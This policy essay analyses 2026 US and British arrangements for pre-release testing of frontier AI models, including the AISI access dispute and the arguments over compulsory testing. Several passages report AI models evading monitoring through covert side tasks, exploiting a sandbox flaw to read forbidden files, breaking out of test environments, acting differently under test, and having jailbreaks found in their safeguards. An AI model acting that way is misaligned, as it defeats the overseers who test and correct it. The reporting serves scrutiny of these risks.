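Money was one consideration for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) wrote on 1 July that the company still relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and open hostility with the administration could have harmed that sale. According to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks*, the administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February and barred it from selling to the government, after the company objected to uses of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Fortune was right, the ban had not ended all of Anthropic's federal business, so the company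 still had contracts to protect while it tried to settle the dispute.

The government was also a useful partner because it could bring together specialists in national security, and Altman called its technical abilities "impressive". OpenAI and Anthropic had given CAISI unreleased models since 2024, long before anyone withdrew a product, so fear cannot explain all of their cooperation. The pressure is clearest in the limits on customers, which both companies publicly opposed.

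A threat of withdrawal can work like the fine in the invented example of two rival firms, but it is much less predictable. Anthropic worked with the US government on testing Fable's safeguards before launch and still had to withdraw the model three days later. A developer that cannot tell what will trigger a penalty has good reason to stay on friendly terms with officials, but it does not know how safe its model has to be.

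### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not publish the text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies.

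Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, as the framework does not assign the review to CAISI or any other single office. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release.

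The framework excludes open-weight models, including American ones, and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, argued in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. That is a fair point about foreign developers, which have little reason to seek Washington's favour, but a weaker reason to leave out American open-weight models, which most need testing before release.

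It is unclear whether the companies formally accepted the arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that those at the meeting had agreed to it. Six days later, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that no participant had publicly described a final agreement.

The framework made reviews voluntary and confidential and limited them to closed models, but it left much of the procedure open. In early September, sources still did not know how a company should approach the government, who would review its model or exactly which models were covered, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One source described the definition of covered models as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for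 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Secrecy, favouritism and the focus on hacking

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Next Web argued that classified tests, undisclosed thresholds and a review window together amounted to a de facto gate that companies could not publicly challenge.

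Officials could have published who reviews a model, how a company can dispute a finding and what happens afterwards without revealing any test questions. The best argument for secrecy, which Campus Technology acknowledges, is that published hacking benchmarks could help attackers, but this does not justify hiding the procedure. The June order classifies the measuring process but not the framework. When reporters raised this distinction, a White House official replied that the government does not have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

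In its statement on the June directive, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases under a law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general standard, halt almost all new releases. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, also criticised the restrictions, writing that the United States was abandoning its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

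Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The three companies that commented on the draft had an early chance to shape rules that affect their competitors, while companies not invited to the August meeting did not know what the framework contained. Officials also help choose the trusted partners, which gain early use of a valuable product. The administration replies in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". An official added in August that the administration was talking to many more companies than those three.

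Officials restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July, so the record does not show that they favoured one leading developer. Two other American developers, Meta and SpaceXAI, released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6's public launch. Anthropic was treated worse than OpenAI, facing an abrupt shutdown rather than a negotiated delay. This may be because its model was already on sale or because it had earlier quarrelled with the administration. Nobody outside the government can tell, because the criteria have not been published.

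The third complaint is that the review is too narrow. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, said the leaked details did not seem to address many of the central worries about AI safety. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking might never count as covered under the June order. The administration could answer that hacking was the most urgent danger in 2026, and that CAISI's separate agreements allow tests for other threats to national security. That answer is reasonable as long as companies keep giving CAISI their models, which the agreements leave up to them.

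The framework also contains no standard for publicly reporting incidents such as July's break-in at Hugging Face, even though the White House finished the framework only weeks later.

America's allies were also waiting for details. In August it was still unclear whether a foreign government could be one of the trusted partners. For Britain, the answer would determine whether AISI saw the most capable American models before or after their release.

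## How Britain lost and regained early access in 2026

AISI tested Anthropic's June models before their release. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have had early access to Mythos and Fable. In September Anthropic launched the next version without giving it to AISI. The press then reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished with them. By mid-October the White House had reportedly changed its mind.

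In July, the Commons science committee had warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for technology it needed for growth and security. In its report, described in eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, the committee cited the American restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

### The model AISI did not get

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with identical parameters. Fable 5.1 has the stronger safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5.1 lets vetted users do sensitive work that Fable 5.1 blocks. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

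The following week the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI, although comparable American bodies had received it. The September case is the first known refusal since Anthropic began sharing unreleased models in June 2024. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 earlier that year without giving AISI time to test it, so Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, was wrong to call the September case the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its tests before release.

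The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, but *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access. Anthropic gave no public reason. Its launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), said only that the model was available to "a set of US organisations". The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones.

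That explains who could use the model, but not fully why AISI could not test it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after the June review, yet AISI could still test it.

The accident in AISI's July tests, which mostly involved Mythos 5, is another possible explanation. Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests afterwards. But that pause would not have stopped AISI from examining the model's safeguards against biological misuse.

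AISI missed a model it had good reason to examine. Anthropic found in its own tests that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had evaluated at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. An outside testing partner also saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it was not supposed to reach.

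Ticong also reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of Anthropic's simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI's tests had exposed the problem in Mythos 5, but the institute could not check the improvement before the launch. It could presumably buy access to Fable 5.1 afterwards like any other customer, but the safeguards would be on and it would be too late to influence the released version.

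OpenAI did give AISI its new model, GPT-6 Astra, before releasing it on 3 September. The Cabinet Office confirmed this in a statement quoted in *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (Lloyd, 2026). The government rarely names a model in this way, and Narayan (2026), then a technology minister, had declined to do so in March. In its September statement, the Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic and said AISI continued to "collaborate closely" with the company.

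Privately, though, British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not have Mythos 5.1 either. It began testing the older Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks.

### The American request

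On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them.

Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributes Politico's account to a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Asked to justify this, the official said "they're American companies" and that the arrangement was already policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

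Sources in both governments therefore agree that the request existed, though no official confirmed it on the record. Anthropic declined to discuss it with Politico, OpenAI declined to discuss it with Bloomberg, and the White House did not respond to either outlet, according to Stan.

The request was about the order of testing, so it did not have to exclude AISI. American agencies could have finished early enough to give the British institute a few weeks with the model before launch. But a company that has chosen a launch date has little time to spare, and if the American review ended the day before launch, AISI would get the model at about the same time as customers. RUSI had observed that Trump's June order reinforced the state's claim to see and assess a model before anyone else, and in September that claim applied even against a close ally.

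It is less clear that the request was the reason AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and Anthropic's announcement mentioned coordination with the American government. But if the policy covered every new frontier model, American agencies must have finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI tested it, or OpenAI must have had more freedom than Anthropic. The policy may also have been newer than the official suggested.

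Anthropic had more reason to be careful. The US government had forced it to withdraw two models in June, and another public quarrel would have come at a bad time. Lloyd reports that Anthropic was expected to start marketing its shares to investors in mid-October at the earliest, in a listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

The evidence is weaker still for the models of 22 September. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. He bases this on Politico's report of the request, and neither company had replied to his questions. The table separates what officials have confirmed about each model from what the press has reported.

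| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI have it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes | Minister in the House of Lords |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Press reports, then AISI's director |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports of the request |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports of the request |
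| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes | AISI's published results |

### The reversal

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more refusals, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

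The British government avoided a public argument. Narayan (2026), by then minister for AI, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, on 23 September, the day before Politico's story. In the letter, the minister said the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not mention access to models or promise a law.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions.

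Reuters saw the change as part of a softer stance on international AI safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. American officials may also have wanted AISI's help, since the British institute has a much larger budget than CAISI, but nobody has confirmed this motive.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its launch, which supports the Telegraph's report and shows that access returned to normal for at least one important OpenAI release. The public evidence does not establish the same for Anthropic. The cyber range results that AISI published after testing Astra covered only OpenAI's models. Anthropic may not have supplied a model, or AISI may just not have run the cyber range test on one yet.

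### The companies before Parliament

The four companies MPs most wanted to question appeared in Parliament two days after the Telegraph's story. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had invited them on 22 September, before the American request became public. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent tests and whether the law should require testing before release.

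Byrne had also struggled to get AISI to meet his committee. The institute had offered a date when members would be away, and in early September the Business and Trade Committee wrote to it that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way.

Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic opened the session on 13 October by explaining the safety concerns that led them to leave. Lord Booth-Smith then spoke for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). De Zoete followed with two senior civil servants.

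The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) confirms that MPs asked all four companies how they worked with AISI, but does not give the individual answers. Byrne said afterwards that the session had revealed "disarray among the tech giants" over safety rules. He also said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act.

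Each company faced the question about AISI with a different record. Anthropic had just withheld a model, and OpenAI had supplied one in September before reportedly holding back two more. Google DeepMind already had a research agreement with AISI, while Meta had listed no government tester for its leading model. The public account of the session does not show whether any of them promised AISI its next model.

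In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that "voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release". The committee soon had a similar problem when it asked Anthropic for the full version of a report by METR on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic refused because the redacted parts could help competitors. On 4 December, Byrne (2026) asked again in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, this time for a confidential copy.

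### Would a British access power have helped?

In 2024 AISI had to persuade companies to share their models, and it succeeded with Anthropic and OpenAI. Persuading them again would not have helped much in September 2026, because the objection came from another government. A company could value AISI's tests and still decide that sharing a model was too risky.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos decision by arguing that an institute that relies on voluntary access "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British legal power to require access would have made it harder for Anthropic to refuse without an explanation. It would also have let a company that wanted to cooperate tell Washington that British law required it to share the model.

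But the company would then face two governments with conflicting demands, and the American one could harm it more. In the invented example of two rival firms, each week off the market cost a firm £30m while its rival was selling, so a 19-day suspension, the length of Fable 5's, would cost about £81m. The firm's British sales were worth £20m. Leaving aside the cost of the test itself, the firm should defy Washington only if it thinks the chance of such a suspension is below about one in four. Otherwise it does better to stop selling in Britain.

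Requiring the test in more countries would change this, but a bigger British fine would not, because the firm can avoid any fine by leaving the market. If a second country of the same size required the same test and accepted AISI's result, the firm would have £40m of sales to protect, and defiance would make sense up to a chance of about one in two.

British law would help even less against a binding American order, such as June's ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models. A company that gave AISI a model despite such an order would break American law, whatever British law required. No legal order is known to have backed the September request, so a British duty would have been more likely to secure access in that case.

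What a compulsory power covered would also depend on its wording. A power limited to products on sale in Britain might not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations, but it could have covered Fable 5.1 if Anthropic sold it in Britain. The two have the same parameters, so a law that defined a model by its parameters could also have let AISI demand a version without the safeguards.

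Because the American request was about which government got access first, Parliament could also forbid the release of a model in Britain until AISI had had access to it for, say, two weeks. American agencies could still go first, and the company could comply with both governments by launching later in Britain. British customers would have to wait, and the delay would not stop attackers from using a model already on sale elsewhere against British networks.

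The EU has had a legal power to demand models since August, but its experience is not yet a good test of compulsion. The Commission holds that power, not the cybersecurity agency that waited months for Mythos 5. A British power would probably work best on Google DeepMind, because it is based in London. But its parent company is American, so Washington could demand its models too.

An agreement between the two governments would deal with the conflict more directly. It could let AISI and CAISI test a model at the same time, as they did with Sonnet and o1 in 2024, or guarantee AISI a fixed period after the American review. Britain would still need a way to deal with companies that refuse access for their own reasons, and a domestic access power would be most useful for that.

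## The argument over compulsory testing at the end of 2026

On 18 November 2026 a committee of MPs published a report on how to close the gaps in Britain's arrangements for frontier AI. Over the next three weeks AISI warned the prime minister that AI's abilities could outpace human control, the prime minister called for independent checks on developers, and the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service asked for testing before release. The business secretary then rejected a British law requiring such testing. People disagreed about whether Britain could require outside testing and still get the models, but few objected to the testing itself.

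### The committee's case for legal powers

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee based much of its case on economics. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but argued that the country would not get the full benefit unless people and businesses trusted AI. AI agents had recently broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards, and the committee thought this had already damaged trust.

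Besides its concerns about access, the committee found that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that companies would disclose incidents, or act "when public and company safety assessments differ". The problem of differing assessments had received less attention than access. Even if AISI receives a model on time and finds a serious danger in it, it has no means of making the company delay the release.

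Four of the ten gaps the committee identified concern testing directly: access powers, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, and the power to restrict or halt deployment. Filling only one would achieve little. Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. A duty to supply evidence would show officials what the developer had tested and where its case was weak, but without access to the model they would have to trust the developer's account. An access power would let independent testers check the claim by running the model, but without the developer's evidence they might spend much of a short testing period repeating its work. A power to halt the release would give the developer a strong reason to act on the results.

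The committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, and researchers to inform that decision. AISI could then keep measuring dangers without having to pass or fail a model itself.

A power to halt a model's release would need a clear standard. In June 2026, a peer complained in the House of Lords that Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos even though AISI had found ways around their safeguards before launch, including some that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. A power to compel access would have made no difference in this case, because AISI already had the models. But AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, so a ban on releasing any model with a known jailbreak would stop nearly all releases.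 Officials would need to specify how much dangerous help a jailbreak may give, and how much skill and time an attacker must need to find it.

The committee does not think testing is enough by itself, and suggests that Britain may need five approaches together: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm could cover dangers that no tester thought to look for, because developers would be responsible for the outcome rather than for completing a list of tests. But courts could usually enforce it only after the damage was done, and it might be hard to prove that the developer was at fault. Tests before release are most useful for dangers that are foreseeable and too serious to leave to the courts.

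### AISI's letter and Burnham's principles

AISI's two directors wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, on 29 November (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passages Burnham read to MPs, in which the directors said companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They did not claim to know how fast AI would advance but believed, while "highly uncertain", that its capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

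They were more definite about existing safety methods, writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. As a sign of how far companies had automated research, they reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. That figure compares a price for computing with wages, so it does not mean that the agents did twice as much useful research.

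The letter gives some support to each side. If nobody knows how to make a model behave reliably, a developer's assurances are a weak basis for releasing one, but a government test cannot establish that it will behave reliably either. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not campaigned for compulsion. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wants to help industry establish good practice, which could later inform formal standards. Because AISI depends on companies' consent, it would have good reason to write this whatever its staff thought.

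Burnham answered questions on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair other committees. He proposed four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
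- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI is a force for good, built for purposes such as science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Burnham wants other countries to accept these principles in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

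The third principle could lead to compulsory testing, but it doesn't specify when the experts do their checks, who appoints them, or whether a developer may refuse them. Burnham told MPs that the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". None of the four principles mentions testing before release or a power to stop a launch. A developer could argue that it meets the first principle because it can switch off its own model. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

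He had some reason for urgency. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and AI tools appeared to have enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. These attacks are good evidence that the threat has grown, but weaker evidence for testing before release, because Burnham did not identify the models the attackers used, and a test would have helped only if it had led a developer to withhold one of those models or protect it better.

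The government also has a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in progress. It would toughen the rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and IT providers, and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. As the Prime Minister's Office describes it, the bill is mainly about organisations that might be attacked. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is comparing the bill's protections with what it has heard about companies' safety tests and incident reporting.

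### The spy chief and the business secretary

Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, spoke at the Doha Forum on 5 December. Lin (2026), in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, reports that she asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release. She also wanted developers to give priority to defenders when a model has serious offensive abilities, and to keep a person at the decision point as AI gains autonomy.

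Metreweli compared testing AI with the safety assessments used in aviation and medicine, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Regulators in both industries can refuse to approve a product, so the comparison points towards compulsory testing, even though she addressed her requests to developers. It is less helpful for designing a test, because a drug company applies to treat a particular condition and can measure the drug's effects on patients. A general-purpose model has many uses, and its abilities change when a user adds tools or trains it further. A test could still examine a few specified dangers, such as help with biological weapons, just as a drug trial examines only some of a drug's possible effects.

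Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, replied to these calls on BBC television the next day. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI and said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. His main worry was that Britain would take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also argued that much of the race was between the United States and China, and that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

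Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds and Burnham do not contradict each other outright. Burnham wants an international agreement on independent checks, while Reynolds opposes Britain acting alone to require them. Business Quarter adds that Burnham has kept open the option of bringing in protections before international talks finish. But even if governments agreed to the Manchester Compact, it would not oblige companies to hand over their models. Each government would still need a national law or some other means of making developers comply. Even if Britain waits for the compact, it might then have to pass the sort of law Reynolds rejected.

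### What the companies want

Some developers have asked for more regulation than the British government is offering. In December, Microsoft published a paper asking for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models. The company had supported licensing these models as early as 2023, although it made its own testing agreement with CAISI only in May 2026.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation. In June his company backed giving government the legal power to block unsafe releases. It had a practical reason to prefer published rules, because it had just been made to withdraw two models without being given a detailed explanation. Its position on British testing is harder to judge, because three months later it launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

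Past objections from OpenAI, Google and Meta suggest what each would want from a law. OpenAI did not want the White House's limits on GPT-5.6 to become normal, but it was objecting to government control over customers, not to testing, which it has allowed for years. Google DeepMind warned in 2023 that nobody had a legitimate way of deciding what test score was safe enough. Meta argued in 2024 that as an American company it should have to follow only American rules, and later refused to sign the EU's code. Meta's objection would be the hardest to satisfy in Britain, because a British law would impose British rules however the test was designed.

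Burnham told MPs that some people in the AI companies had said that "intervention is needed". He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. Calling for intervention in private does not mean accepting a particular test with a deadline and a penalty. Still, the invented example of two rival firms shows why a company might sincerely want a rule it would never follow alone.

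### Would Britain lose the models?

Reynolds's warning concerns two kinds of access. British customers might be unable to buy a model, or AISI might be unable to test it early, and either could happen without the other.

British customers would lose access to a model if its developer decided that sales in Britain did not justify meeting the testing requirement. The EU's experience is somewhat reassuring, because most of the leading American developers signed its code even though the law behind it lets the Commission demand access to their models. But the EU is a much larger market, and Britain's condition would be stricter, because a developer can launch in the EU without waiting for the Commission to test anything.

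A law could limit the burden of compulsory testing by applying only to models with a large jump in dangerous abilities, setting a short deadline, and accepting results from another government's tests if AISI could examine them. Anthropic and OpenAI already have experience of preparing models for AISI, so a modest duty would add little to their work. A company that has never used a government tester would have more work to do, and so more reason to delay its British launch. Such a law would probably delay some launches, but Britain seems unlikely to lose every leading model.

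The officials' fear about AISI is also reasonable. Companies have given the institute prototype safeguards and their models' full reasoning, but a cautious lawyer might advise them to give a regulator only what the law required. Even if a separate regulator held the power, companies would know that AISI's findings could lead to a penalty.

Reynolds is right that a British law on compulsory testing could strain relations with foreign developers, but Britain already depends on decisions it can't control. AISI lost access in September even though Britain had no such law, and reportedly regained it only when American officials changed their minds.

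His claim that no one country could pass such a law is too strong if he meant it literally. Parliament can regulate products sold in Britain, and California passed its own frontier AI law without a federal one. The claim is more defensible if he meant that Britain alone cannot slow the international race. A testing law could still be useful without slowing the race, because it could warn British hospitals, banks and power companies of what a new model can do and give them time to prepare before attackers get it.

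### Cost and delay

Metreweli also compared worldwide spending on building AI, which she put at more than £2 trillion a year, with AISI's funding for testing it, which she put at £80 million. Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, gives AISI's funding as 0.004% of that spending.

AISI does not need to match what companies spend on data centres and training, because testing a finished model costs far less than building one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168, although the range took five months to build. Specialist staff are probably the scarcer resource, because AI companies can pay them much more than a government can. The business committee warns that Britain must keep refreshing its expertise to understand the risks.

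Compulsion would add to AISI's work. The institute would have to test models from companies that now send it nothing, and would probably have to defend its findings against legal challenges. The Budget allocated another £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the Prime Minister's Office does not say how much of that is for AISI. A charge on developers could help fund the work. One ten-thousandth of the spending Metreweli cited would be £200 million a year, two and a half times AISI's present funding, though Britain could not levy a charge on worldwide spending.

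Without enough staff, the institute could keep companies waiting indefinitely for compulsory tests. A deadline would prevent this. Parliament might allow three weeks for most models and a few more when early results show a large jump in ability. The deadline should run from the day testers have a working connection to the model. If it ran from the day a company promised access, technical problems at the company could use up the time. If testers missed the deadline, the company could launch, so an underfunded institute would end up approving models by default.

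Delay also harms defenders, as OpenAI pointed out. A hospital cannot use a new model to find flaws in its network until testing is finished. Developers could reduce this harm by giving defenders priority, as Metreweli asked. Trusted organisations could use a model under close supervision while testers finished their work, much as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. Officials would then have to choose the organisations fairly, which the United States government did not visibly do.

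### Large firms and a dependent tester

Rules often favour large firms because some costs are the same for firms of every size. If preparing a model for testing costs £5 million, a company with £500 million in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on it, while a company with £50 billion would spend 0.01%. A large developer that supports compulsory testing may sincerely want safer models and also expect the rule to burden smaller rivals more, so its support is weak evidence that the rule would be good for the public.

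Exempting small companies would reduce the burden but would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Exempting models that show little dangerous ability would be better, and developers could check for that ability cheaply with public tests run on Inspect. The state could also do the harder tests for free. A small developer would still have to wait for the results, and it may have less money to keep operating in the meantime.

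A tester can also become too close to the companies it tests. AISI recruits from leading developers, relies on their engineers to help it get the most out of a model, and lets companies review some findings before publication. The government that pays for AISI also wants those companies to invest in Britain. This gives a sceptic some reason to wonder whether AISI has softened a result, but it doesn't show that AISI has done so.

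A tester with a legal right to see the next model would have less to fear from publishing a critical report about the current one. But its staff could still hope for a job at the company later, and companies would have more reason to lobby a tester with power over their launches. Parliament could require a waiting period before staff move to a developer whose models they have tested, and a second team could repeat the most important tests.

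### What a pass would be worth

A further objection is that compulsory testing might make people overconfident. AISI's letter strengthens this objection, because the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Testers can miss a model's capabilities because they have too little time or because the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

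A hypothetical example shows how a test could do more harm than good. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability. A poor test catches 3 of the 10 and raises no false alarms, so 97 models pass, 7 of them dangerous. If customers and officials stay as careful as before, the test still helps because it stops 3 dangerous models. But suppose people relax because the models passed, and each remaining dangerous model becomes twice as likely to cause harm. The expected harm from the 7 models would then equal that from 14 before, which is more than the 10 would have caused with no test. A better test that catches 8 of the 10 leaves only 2, so even if people relax just as much, the expected harm is less than half what it would be with no test.

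In this example, the test has to catch more than half the dangerous models to outweigh the carelessness. Nobody knows the real figures, but officials can influence both by investing in better tests and by not certifying models as "safe". A useful report would state what testers tried, what they found, how long they had and which dangers they did not examine. It should also expire when the developer makes a large change to the model.

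Companies would probably advertise good results from a state test even if the report stated the test's limits. But they already describe their own tests in system cards, and without a state test people often have to rely on the word of the company selling the model. An independent report with clearly stated limits would mislead them less than the company's own assurances.

### Open-weight models made abroad

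A British testing law would have the least effect on models that developers in other countries publish for anyone to download. "Released models cannot be recalled," Metreweli said in Doha. Alibaba reported in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. This is a count of downloads rather than users, but it suggests that a recall notice would achieve little.

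The business committee lists insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate gap. A testing duty could work well for a company that publishes model weights from Britain, or that sells other services there and could lose that business. A Chinese laboratory with no British business could upload its model without dealing with a British official. Blocking the website hosting it would inconvenience honest users but barely slow a capable criminal.

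Open models still trail closed ones in hacking ability by some months, so a test of a closed model can warn defenders of what attackers will soon be able to download. This is a reason to test closed models even though critics could argue that doing so is pointless if attackers can download open ones. A law could also make companies that offer an open model as a paid service in Britain responsible for testing their version, which would cover many ordinary business uses.

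RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* looks at what the police can do after a model is released. It urges Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely. This would help catch some offenders, but a conviction may come long after the damage.

Only cooperation with China could bring Chinese models into testing before release. Metreweli said the two countries could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, and "testing and evaluation" despite their other disputes. The Chinese government has far more influence over Alibaba or DeepSeek than Britain could gain through a law. It is unclear whether China would let foreign testers see a valuable model early, or whether Britain would accept Chinese test results without checking them. China is a member of the G20, so the talks on the Manchester Compact will give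 Britain a chance to raise the issue.

### Dangers that arise before release

A test just before launch cannot prevent harm that a model causes during development, as in July's break-in at Hugging Face. AISI wrote in October that risks were "now emerging earlier", during development. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written a paper with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Their remark does not show how often this happens or at which companies.

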